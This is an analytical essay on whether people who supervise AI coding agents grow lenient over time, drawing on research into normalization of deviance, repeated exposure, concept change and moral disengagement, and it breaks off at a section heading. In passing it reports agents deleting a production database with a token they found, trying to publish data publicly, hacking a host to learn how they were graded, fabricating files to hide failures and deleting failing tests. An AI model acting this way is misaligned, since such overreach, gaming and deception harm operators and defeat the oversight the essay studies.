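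Anthropic's account of its own use of Claude Code includes near misses that can be read as successes or as warnings. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete machines that were training AI models. The classifier blocked both attempts, and Anthropic accurately presents them as harm it prevented. But the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, so a supervisor might reasonably take these cases as a warning about what the agent will attempt when a check fails.

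The experiments tested individuals, but normalization of deviance happens in groups, usually over years. Colleagues might strengthen the effect by reassuring one another, or weaken it if one of them insists that they escaped harm last time only by luck.

### Rehberger and Brandwine on AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or skip human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'" He is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. In his view, companies "confuse the absence of a successful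 attack with the presence of robust security".

This argument contains two claims that need different support. The first, that a lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of security, holds by logic alone. The rule of three assumes a steady rate of harm, but an attacker may ignore a company for a year and then strike on the day it becomes worthwhile. The second, that companies relax oversight over time because nothing has gone wrong, is about behavior, and the passages Willison quotes support it with an analogy to NASA rather than measurements.

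Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that he expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. He gives no data for this prediction.

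Brandwine calls this normalization of deviance, but his example of the nurse fits alert fatigue better. Nobody on the ward has decided that emergencies can go unanswered, and the nurse would be horrified to learn of the missed one. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, published two months later, supports his prediction that people make poor approval decisions, but it also concerns attention within a session rather than a group's standard.

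Amazon's alternative, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", gives each agent its own identity and logs on whose behalf it acted. Whoever deployed the agent answers for any damage, even if they didn't approve each step. This may encourage people to think before they deploy an agent. It is less likely to stop normalization of deviance, because people who have come to believe that a practice is safe don't expect to answer for it.

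### Blanket permissions in Claude Code

Many users no longer approve every action individually, according to Anthropic's figures. Of all active command-line users in June 2026, 49.5% had written an allow-rule, which lets certain actions run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent of users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

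The growth could occur without a decline in standards, though it looks like one. An allow-rule stays in place until someone removes it, so the share of users who have one tends to rise. If 2% of the users without a rule wrote one each week and nobody deleted any, the share would rise from 49.5% by about five points in five weeks, even if people were no more willing to write rules than a year earlier. The figure for bypassed checks counts sessions, not people, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it.

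These figures also don't show what standard people started with. Asking before each command was Anthropic's default, and Anthropic also supplies bypass mode, so a developer who turns it on may not be departing from any standard of their own. To find out whether a team has normalized deviance, someone would have to trace how its permission rules came about.

| Explanation | What the history of the rules would show |
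|---|---|
| Normalized deviance | The team once required approval for these commands and widened the exceptions step by step, only because nothing had gone wrong |
| Sensible adaptation | The team widened the exceptions after testing the agent or adding a safeguard, and kept approval where mistakes would be costly |
| A badly set original rule | People turned approval off almost at once, before they had any record to rely on, because it was unworkable |

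A badly set rule probably explains much of the pattern. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the classifier because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers and policymakers tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them few ways to do it. New users of Claude Code also let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which long experience without harm can't explain.

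Nearly everyone with an allow-rule had one that let the agent do almost anything. This makes sensible adaptation a weaker explanation, because someone who had learned that certain commands were harmless could have allowed only those. Such a broad rule could still be sensible if the agent works in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, so an investigator would need to know where each rule applies.

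The isolation also has to work. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it searched for others, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's production database and the backups. Anyone who had relaxed their supervision because the agent was in staging, or because there were backups, would have been relying on protections that the token made useless. The case shows how much damage an overly broad permission can do, but it isn't evidence of normalization, because the token may have been too broad from the start.

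A badly set rule can also lead to normalized deviance. A team that has learned to ignore approval prompts because most are pointless no longer has a working standard for the few commands that need a check, and nobody may notice when the team starts ignoring those prompts too. Replacing the rule openly avoids this. Anthropic replaced its rule this way when it made the classifier the default and published its reasons, which outsiders can dispute.

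### Is it only hindsight?

Critics can object that people identify normalization of deviance only after a disaster, when any earlier compromise looks like a cause. The research on near misses gives this objection some support. In an article that Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen report that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. But if 1,000 companies each accepted an anomaly and ten of them later suffered a disaster because of it, a study of those ten would find an accepted anomaly behind every disaster, even though 99% of the 1,000 companies came to no harm.

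The loss of a second shuttle is a partial answer. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book appeared, Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat the loss of foam, which violated the shuttle's design requirements, as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the flight. NASA had repeated the pattern Vaughan described. But this was not a fully independent test of her account, because she worked for the board and, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter of its report on history as a cause of the accident. Both cases were also studied because they ended in disaster.

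Dillon and Tinsley's experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, because the researchers chose who would learn of a near miss and then measured what people did next. A group has normalized deviance if records show that it accepted larger and larger departures from a written standard only because nothing had gone wrong, whether or not anyone ever gets hurt. Hindsight distorts judgments of how likely those departures were to cause harm, which is a separate question.

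Rehberger's warning came before the most prominent agent failures of 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Such incidents show that agents can cause serious trouble, but they confirm Rehberger's account only if the people in charge had loosened their safeguards because earlier runs went well. These agents were also not following an attacker's hidden instructions, so the incident provides little evidence about prompt injection.

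For a fair test, researchers could record the permission rules of several hundred teams before anything goes wrong, note which teams had widened their rules without new tests or safeguards, and then count harmful events in all the teams for a year. They would need to compare teams that do similar work with similar agents, because teams with the broadest permissions may also give their agents the riskiest jobs.

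## Repeated exposure and changing moral judgement

A supervisor who keeps seeing an AI agent do the same wrong thing may come to have a weaker emotional or moral reaction to it, which psychologists call desensitization. This is value drift only if the supervisor's judgement of the act changes too. A developer can stop being irritated by an agent that edits files outside its project and still refuse to allow it.

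Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people read headlines, sorted colored dots or judged research proposals for about two weeks at most. None of them measured the moral standards of AI supervisors over months, so any conclusion about supervisors is an inference.

### The moral repetition effect

People judge a misdeed a little less harshly if they have read about it before. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants rated misdeeds such as sharing fake news, business misconduct and everyday wrongs. They rated the misdeeds they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment than those they were reading about for the first time.

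In those experiments, participants gave their ratings only minutes after reading. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect also occurs in daily life. For 15 days they texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, and paid them to reply with how interesting each one was. Some headlines came once and others every day. On day 16, participants rated eight of these headlines and eight new ones from 0 to 100 for how unethical the behavior was. The repeated headlines averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85.

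People usually hear a spreading story from several sources, so Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, had each repeated report come from a different news outlet or person. The article's supplement describes two more experiments of this kind, and both showed a small drop.

| Experiment | People | New misdeeds | Repeated misdeeds | Effect size (dz) |
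|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron, two experiments with headlines | 1,261 | | about 3 points lower | 0.25 |
| Pillai and colleagues, text messages | 607 | 80.85 | 79.40 | 0.12 |
| Brady and Effron, different news outlets | 1,003 | 70.52 | 68.65 | 0.11 |
| Brady and Effron, different social media users | 807 | 75.67 | 72.58 | 0.15 |

The effect size dz is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.12 means about 55 people in 100 would rate the repeated misdeeds less harshly and 45 more harshly.

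More than one research group has found the effect, and for more than one kind of misdeed. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, report a conceptual replication with a larger set of false headlines. *True and Moral by Repetition* describes an experiment in which people thought it less wrong to apply a positive stereotype to someone if they had seen the stereotype before.

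But a drop of one to three points would rarely change a decision. If a supervisor objects to any action they rate 60 or higher, a drop of 1.4 points changes their decision only on actions they once would have rated between 60 and 61.4. If their ratings were spread evenly over the scale, that would be about 14 actions in 1,000. Nor does such a small drop mean that participants came to approve of what they read about, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, which was one of the headlines in the text-message study.

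Supervisors may see the same violation far more often than these participants did. Pillai and colleagues found that each further viewing mattered less than the one before, with the rating falling by about 0.80 × ln(n) points after n viewings. The drop is 0.6 points after two viewings and 2.2 points after 16, the maximum in the experiment. If the curve continued, 1,000 viewings would lower the rating by 5.5 points. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that most of the effect comes early and that repetition alone would not make a serious wrong seem acceptable.

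### How anger affects the verdict

The proposed explanation is that people judge how wrong something is partly by how angry it makes them, and that this anger fades with repetition. In the text-message study, participants reported about two points less anger at the repeated misdeeds. In the researchers' statistical model, reduced anger accounted for 0.97 points of the estimated 1.43-point drop in how wrong participants rated the misdeeds, and a sense that the misdeeds were less unusual accounted for another 0.25. The model can't prove that these factors changed participants' judgements, since people may also report less anger because they have decided that something isn't so bad.

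Effron has stronger evidence, because one experiment changed how people made the judgment. When participants were told to judge by reason and not emotion, repetition made no difference to their verdicts.

This result makes it less clear that the effect is value drift. A supervisor who approves an action on gut feeling may be more lenient than they were in the first week, yet reach the same verdict as before if they stop to reason. The rested-supervisor test encourages reasoning, so it would probably show no change in their standard even though their everyday decisions had changed.

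The effect involves a loss of anger, so it should apply mainly to faults that make people angry. Few people are morally outraged when an agent edits the wrong configuration file. Lying about having run the tests, or copying customers' medical records to a public site, is more like the corporate wrongdoing in the headlines. Even then, the supervisor can stop the agent, while the participants could only read about what a company had done. The participants also saw the same description each time, whereas an agent's violations vary. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to different descriptions of one wrong but have not tested this.

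Repetition can also dull people's feelings about a misdeed without changing how wrong they judge it to be. Brady and Effron reasoned that hearing about a misdeed from many sources dulls anger but also signals that many people condemn it. In one experiment, they told participants that each repeated misdeed had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer softened their moral judgements. Colleagues who openly object each time an agent repeats a violation might have some of the same effect, because a supervisor who no longer feels anything about the violation would still see that others think it matters.

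In the experiment with social media users, repetition lowered ratings by 3.92 points among the half of participants who imagined that their ratings would be public, and by 2.25 points among those who expected privacy. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that publishing supervisors' decisions would keep the supervisors strict.

A supervisor of many agents may also come to see a violation as normal because so many of them commit it. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* describes an experiment in which people read about imaginary cities where either one person often did something or many people each did it rarely. When many people did it, participants thought the city's inhabitants would find it more acceptable (0.72 against 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1). Participants' own ratings differed much less (0.64 against 0.61), and mostly for behavior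 that was neither good nor bad. By analogy, a supervisor who sees ten agents each skip a test once may conclude that skipping tests is normal among agents, but still think that they shouldn't do it.

### Violations that grow slowly

An agent might never do anything shocking but go slightly further beyond its instructions each month. The best-known experiment on whether observers accept such gradual change is no longer good evidence. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars of pennies, each of which held about $10. Half the participants saw honest estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates rise to $14 by about 40 cents a round. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them,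 compared with 24% in the group that had seen the jump.

In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on their joint papers, that a direct replication had not confirmed the paper's results and that he no longer stood by its claims. Harvard's investigators had separately found research misconduct by Gino in four other papers, according to The Atlantic. Gino denies wrongdoing.

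Even a successful replication would not show whether people had become more tolerant of exaggeration or had come to misjudge the jars. In a second experiment, Gino and Bazerman asked participants to make their own estimates after watching the others. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, while those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. If that difference is real, some people approved inflated estimates because they had misjudged the jars. A supervisor who has watched an agent's changes grow from 50 lines to 500 might likewise lose track of what a small change looks like. Showing them an early change next to a recent one would correct this, but it wouldn't help someone who had come to think that large unreviewed changes were fine.

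Studies of people's own misconduct disagree about whether small steps lead to large ones. David Welsh and colleagues concluded from four experiments that getting away with minor infractions makes it easier to justify serious ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. But in experiments by Köbis and colleagues, described by PsyPost, people could gain an advantage by bribing an official, either with one large favor or with a small favor followed by a large one, and they were much more likely to offer the bribe when they could do it in a single step. Neither set of experiments tested what people tolerate in an agent they are watching. The case of the shuttle engineers is better evidence of gradual erosion in observers, although it concerns a group's belief about risk.

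### When violations become rare

As an agent improves, its supervisor sees fewer violations and may become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rarer, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Participants also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rarer.

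One experiment came close to supervision, because participants judged whether proposed scientific studies were ethical. Scientific American reports that the researchers wrote hundreds of mock proposals and had independent raters confirm that they ranged from ethical to unethical. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that as the unethical proposals became rarer, participants started to identify innocuous ones as unethical. In other experiments, the shift persisted even when participants were warned about it, or were instructed and paid to resist it.

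The change also works in reverse. Scientific American describes a case in which participants' idea of blue narrowed and they called fewer dots blue.

People would behave this way if they judged each case partly by comparison with the others they had seen. Suppose a supervisor always objects to the worst 20 of every 1,000 actions. If 20 of them are serious violations, the supervisor objects to exactly those 20. If the agent improves and commits only five, the supervisor objects to those five and to 15 harmless actions. If an update makes the agent worse and it commits 100, the supervisor lets 80 through. Real supervisors don't work to a quota, but judging even partly by comparison would make them too strict with a good agent and too lenient with a bad one.

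Comparing cases is sometimes the right way to decide. Gilbert gives the example of an emergency room, where a patient with a broken arm has to wait if the room is full of gunshot victims but could see a doctor sooner on a quiet day. The order of treatment should depend on who else is there. Similarly, a supervisor with 50 alerts and time to review ten should start with the worst. But whether an agent may delete a customer's files doesn't depend on how many other agents did so that day.

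An earlier finding seems to point the other way, because people who search for rare targets miss more of them.

| Effect | If the supervisor sees many small violations | If the supervisor sees almost none |
|---|---|---|
| Moral repetition | Each violation seems slightly less wrong | A new violation gets the full reaction |
| Concept change | Fewer actions count as violations | Harmless actions begin to count as violations |
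| Low-prevalence effect | The supervisor finds a larger share of them | The supervisor misses a larger share of them |

These predictions can all be true of the same person. The low-prevalence effect comes from tasks in which people search for a definite object, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Levari's participants saw each item plainly and decided whether it belonged in a category. A supervisor whose agent almost never misbehaves might therefore miss a deletion hidden in a long log but object to a harmless file rename shown in a prompt.

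Among GitHub reviewers, the share of reviews that asked for changes halved between their earliest and latest reviews. If agents' code was improving and reviewers had widened their idea of a fault, that share would have stayed about the same. The records therefore give little sign that concept change dominates in practice, though it may have slowed the decline.

It's also unclear how long the widening lasts. Levari and colleagues changed how often things appeared during an experiment, and people's judgments followed, which suggests that the judgments could move back just as fast. A supervisor who became stricter with a well-behaved agent might relax again within days of a bad update. The company would then have a lenient supervisor when it most needed a strict one, even if this wasn't lasting value drift.

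### Content moderators

Content moderators review posts that may break a platform's rules, and some look at violence, abuse and false claims all day for months. They are probably the best available example of prolonged exposure to wrongdoing at work. *The Trauma Floor*, Casey Newton's 2019 article for The Verge, describes moderators who reviewed Facebook posts for a contractor in Phoenix. Some told Newton they had come to believe conspiracy theories they were reviewing, and one employee was promoting the idea that the Earth is flat.

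These moderators had changed their beliefs about facts, which is different from caring less about wrongdoing. The text-message study found both changes at once. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how true headlines were, participants rated false headlines 51.12 if they had seen them before and 47.33 if they hadn't. Lin and colleagues later found the same kind of effect in professional moderators, and found that getting them to think about accuracy countered it (*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, 2024).

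An agent can also repeat a false claim, such as that a failing test is unreliable and safe to ignore. A supervisor who reads this every day may start to believe it and approve changes they would have stopped at first. They would still think it wrong to ignore a test that had found a real bug. As with NASA's engineers, correcting the belief might be enough to correct the decisions.

Newton's reporting also describes moderators with symptoms of trauma, some of which continued after they left the job. Prolonged exposure seems to have made these people more sensitive, rather than numb, to at least some kinds of content. Moderators who found the work unbearable were also more likely to quit, so a team of long-serving moderators could look hardened even if no individual had changed.

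Interviews can't establish how common these changes are, because journalists hear mostly from people who have something to report, and nobody recorded what these moderators believed or felt before they started. People who supervise coding agents also rarely see anything so disturbing. The moderators' experience shows that striking changes of belief can follow long exposure at work, but it is not a basis for estimating how often the same would happen to AI supervisors.

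### When a changed standard is an improvement

Some people change their standards because they have learned more about the work. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of developers who graded language model outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. As they saw more outputs, they added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones.

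In supervision this can look just like erosion. Suppose a developer starts with the rule that an agent may not change anything outside its project folder. After reading 200 changes, the developer notices that one shared settings file has to be updated whenever the project changes, and that blocking these updates causes errors. The developer then allows changes to that file but to nothing else outside the folder. Another developer starts with the same rule, sees the agent break it 200 times, and stops objecting to any change outside the folder. Both now approve actions they once refused, and both would do so even when rested and paying full attention.

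The first developer changed their mind after learning a fact about the project, and could explain the exception to someone who had never seen the agent at work. The second can say only that the agent always does this. Frequent violations can be a reason to ask whether a rule makes sense, but they are not evidence that breaking it is harmless.

To check whether new facts or repeated exposure changed the developer's standard, someone could give those facts to a competent colleague who has not watched the agent and ask them to judge the same action. If the colleague agrees with the new standard, the facts probably justify it. If the colleague still objects, exposure may have changed the developer's standard. But the colleague could be wrong, and experienced people often know things they find hard to put into words, so disagreement should lead to a closer look at the action rather than settle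 the matter in the colleague's favor.

The direction of the changes is another clue. People who learn from outputs should tighten some rules when they find faults they hadn't thought of, and drop others that turn out to be pointless. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, the chance of eight loosening changes in a row would be 1 in 256. A long run of loosening is suspicious, though it could also mean that the original rules were far too strict.

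A developer who has learned that updates to the settings file are harmless should also think this of the updates they blocked in the first week, and be able to say what they had overlooked. Someone who still condemns the early cases but approves identical new ones hasn't learned anything about the action. Checking this requires a record of the early cases, because people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

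### Moving toward the agent's judgment

As well as exposing its supervisor to violations, an agent presents a view of what is acceptable, for example by describing a risky step as routine. The supervisor's judgment may move toward that view.

Glickman and Sharot tested something similar in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces were on average more happy or more sad, and they leaned slightly toward sad. An AI system that learned from their answers leaned further in the same direction. New participants who saw the system's answers while making their own judgments became more inclined to answer "sad". People who saw other people's answers did not show the same growing bias, partly because those answers had only the small original bias, which the AI system had amplified.

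The same research found that an accurate AI system improved people's judgments, so moving toward the agent's judgment can be an improvement. For example, a supervisor who knows little about security may get better at spotting dangerous commands by working with an agent that flags them.

The experiments with faces show that people can absorb a bias from an AI system within a session, but not that they would absorb its moral standard over months. Judging the average mood of some faces is very different from deciding whether an agent may copy a customer's data. People care less about the faces than about their views on privacy, and they may change their judgments of faces more easily. In the experiment with imaginary cities, people's own judgments of clearly bad behavior changed little even when many people did it.

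Researchers could test whether supervisors adopt their agent's judgment by randomly assigning them to a cautious agent or a bold one. The cautious agent would ask before any change outside its project, while the bold one would describe such changes as normal and ask to make them. Both groups would judge the same actions before they started supervising and again some months later. If supervisors do adopt their agent's judgment, those with the cautious agent should become stricter and those with the bold one more lenient.

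Repeated exposure could produce the same pattern, because supervisors of the bold agent would also see more violations. A third group would help to separate the explanations. Its agent would make as many out-of-project changes as the bold one but describe each as a departure from its instructions. If supervisors in this group stayed stricter than those with the bold agent, the agent's descriptions must have had an effect beyond that of repeated exposure.

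### When approvals become training data

If supervisors become more lenient and developers train agents on their approvals, the agents may learn to do what the supervisors now allow. This is a variant of Mitchell and colleagues' still unconfirmed hypothesis that careless approvals teach agents to produce work that invites more careless approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues have loss of attention in mind, but a changed standard could corrupt the training data more thoroughly. The supervisor in the signal detection example initially approves 84% of harmless actions and 16% of faulty ones. Training on these decisions gives the agent a strong reason to avoid faults, because the supervisor approves harmless actions 68 percentage points more often. If the supervisor's sensitivity falls, so that they approve 50% of faulty actions, the gap shrinks to 34 points, but the agent still has a reason to avoid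 every kind of fault.

Suppose instead that the supervisor has come to accept changes outside the project and approves 84% of them, the same rate as for harmless actions, so the gap for this kind of fault is zero. Training on these approvals would not teach the agent to avoid such changes, and training on completed tasks would encourage them if they also helped the agent finish faster. Collecting more approvals from the same supervisor would not help, because the missing objections are not random errors that average out. Other supervisors would correct the data only if their standards had not shifted in the same way.

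An agent could also learn which parts of its work its supervisor is unlikely to inspect, and take shortcuts there. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on "agentic upward deception", in which agents under some conditions hid failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. That work does not show that careless approvals taught the agents to do this.

The loop also depends on how developers use approvals. An approval of a command in the middle of a task may never reach a training set, or may have little weight compared with automatic tests of whether the code works. Developers are also turning to feedback from AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues reasonably regard this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also reduce the influence of careless approvals and so weaken this loop.

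Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on human preferences would not by itself correct the problem. Users could give low ratings to agents that make supervision harder, but they tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less skeptical, so their ratings would reward that output instead. Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals in training only if developers also checked them against an independent measure of how well people were supervising.

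Evidence that supervisors grow careless does little to show whether agents learn from that carelessness. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of a small agent, one on decisions supervisors made when they were new to the job and one on decisions the same people made after months of it. New supervisors who did not know which copy was which would then judge both agents' work. If the copy trained on later decisions committed more faults and hid them better, that would be the first direct support for the hypothesis.

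## Moral disengagement and felt responsibility

A supervisor can notice a faulty action, think it wrong and still let it through because they don't feel responsible for stopping it. Moral disengagement, as psychologists call it, makes this possible by letting people keep a moral standard without applying it to their own conduct.

The evidence comes from simulations, imagined workplace cases and accounts of accidents, and none of it follows people who supervise AI agents for months.

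### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the theory of moral disengagement. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that people usually refrain from doing what they think is wrong because they would condemn themselves for it. But this self-censure doesn't always operate, and people have eight ways of preventing it, so two people with the same standards may behave quite differently.

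| Mechanism | What the person does | How a supervisor might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a good cause | "Customers need this fix tonight, so skipping the security test is the right thing to do" |
| Euphemistic labeling | Gives the harm a harmless name | Calls the deletion of customer records "cleanup" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the harm with something worse | "The last agent wiped the whole database, and this one only lost a day's data" |
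| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the action to an authority | "The company chose this agent and told us to use it" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the responsibility over many people | "Two other reviewers will look at this after me" |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids or plays down the effects | Approves a mass email without checking who will get it |
| Dehumanization | Thinks of the victims as less than human | Thinks of people whose medical data leaked as "rows" |
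| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims or the circumstances | "They should have kept a backup" |

Bandura's examples of moral disengagement include massacres, executions and arms dealing, in which people help to cause harm. A supervisor of AI agents more often fails to prevent harm, and many of an agent's faults have no obvious victim to dehumanize or blame. Of Bandura's mechanisms, displacement of responsibility, diffusion of responsibility and disregard of consequences therefore seem most relevant to supervisors.

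Supervisors can easily displace responsibility onto an employer that has chosen the agent, set its permissions and told staff to use it. Bandura distinguishes a person's duty to superiors from their accountability for the effects of what they do, and notes that someone can take the duty seriously while feeling no accountability. A supervisor who answers every approval prompt promptly and follows each procedure may feel no accountability for the results, and their manager would have no reason to complain until something went wrong.

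Diffusion of responsibility becomes more likely as an organization adds checks. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, people could punish others' mistakes with electric shocks (which nobody actually received). They chose harsher shocks when a group set the level than when each person was individually responsible. In supervision, each reviewer may rely on the others to catch faults. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of faults would together catch 96%. If each catches only 50% because the other is there, together they would catch 75%, less than the 80% that one would catch working alone.

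People disregard consequences more easily when they can't see them. Bandura cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which fewer people followed orders to hurt someone when they could see and hear the victim. An agent's supervisor usually sees a command or a list of changed files and never meets the customers whose records a command deletes.

### Wrong, but not mine to stop

A desensitized person reacts less to a wrong, while someone who has disengaged may react as strongly as ever when another person does it but doesn't feel responsible for doing it themselves. To tell these states apart, an examiner would have to ask a rested supervisor three questions about an action they allowed.

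| | Is the action wrong? | Does it bother you? | Was it up to you to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of attention | Yes, once someone points it out | Yes | Yes |
| Desensitization | Yes, though perhaps less so | Less than before | Yes |
| Moral disengagement | Yes | Perhaps, but without guilt | No |
| Value drift | No | No | There was nothing to stop |

If disengagement causes a lasting drop in a supervisor's catch rate, it counts as vigilance drift, because their standard hasn't changed. But the supervisor may have noticed every fault and let some pass, in which case clearer warnings and more rest wouldn't help.

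Some cases of moral disengagement will look like value drift. Moral justification, euphemisms and flattering comparisons change how the action itself appears, so a supervisor who relies on them may tell the examiner that the action was acceptable. The examiner could then describe the same action plainly, without the excuse, as if another team's agent had done it. A supervisor who condemns the action in that case still holds the old standard but isn't applying it to their own work.

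Disengagement and desensitization can also develop together. Bandura argues that people disengage gradually, often without noticing, and gives the example of a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions. The guard displaced responsibility when he said "I never pulled the trigger". He also said that he used to think about the executions after he got home, but that in the end "it was just another job", which sounds more like desensitization. His account shows how the change can feel, but one man's memory isn't enough to establish what caused it.

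### A drone with one button left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. They had 274 people watch ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone had a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing.

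The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system grayed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one. The correct action was available in each of the first nine rounds. The researchers rigged the tenth so that every action led to a crash, and asked participants how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

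Participants with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Software could therefore remove most of the options without making people feel less responsible, as long as it left them some choice.

The participants with one action could only accept the system's choice or do nothing, and the drone would have crashed either way, so they were right to feel less responsible. Moral disengagement means disowning responsibility that one has, so their answers aren't a clear example of it. The other participants couldn't have saved the drone either, but they felt more responsible, probably because they thought a different choice might have worked. Felt responsibility seems to have depended on whether people appeared to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering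 choices that make no difference, and they argue that such choices shouldn't count as human oversight.

Removing the last choice also greatly improved performance. Participants with one action decided faster and made the most correct decisions, partly because that action was always correct until the final round. Participants with two actions kept the sense of responsibility that those with one action lost, but they did not do significantly better than those with all six.

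The restriction could still do more good than harm if the system is fallible. Suppose the system picks the right action 98 times in 100, and a supervisor who chooses freely gets it right 80 times. Restricting the supervisor to the system's choice leads to 2 mistakes instead of 20, even if the supervisor never objects. The restriction does more harm than good only if the system's mistakes are, on average, more than ten times as harmful as the supervisor's. That is possible with agents, since deleting one production database may do more harm than many small errors.

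Like the one-action screen, an approval prompt offers a single action to accept or refuse. In the experiment, refusing meant that the drone crashed, and participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. A supervisor who refuses an agent's command can usually ask for something else and lose only a little time. An approval prompt therefore leaves a more meaningful choice, if the supervisor understands the command and has time to think of an alternative.

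### Cheating through a machine

People may also feel less responsible for a wrong if they have a machine do it. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the share of participants who were honest.

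| How participants reported the number | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player's data to train the machine | About half |
| They set a goal for the machine, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. To cheat by writing a rule, someone has to tell the machine to report a false number, such as a six when the die shows a two, whereas asking for profit involves no mention of false numbers. This fits displaced responsibility, but the shares measure what people did rather than how responsible they felt. Some participants may also have chosen a setting between accuracy and profit without thinking of it as cheating.

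The machines also cheated on request more often than people did. When the instructions explicitly asked for full dishonesty in the die-roll task, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Newer models may behave differently. A machine may be less likely than a human assistant to refuse a dishonest request from the person delegating the task.

These people were delegating rather than supervising. They gave an instruction before anything happened and profited from the lie. A supervisor judges an action that the agent proposes or has already taken, and may gain nothing from letting it through. A careless supervisor fails to stop an action rather than setting it in motion.

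The difference matters less when the supervisor is also the user. A developer who tells an agent to make all the tests pass by five o'clock has set a goal much like "maximize profit". If the agent deletes a failing test, the developer gets passing tests without having asked for the deletion, and has a reason not to look closely. To test supervision, researchers could have an agent propose inflated die rolls and ask participants to approve or reject each report. If far more people approved false reports than made them on their own, the effect would extend to supervisors.

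### When the partner is an AI system

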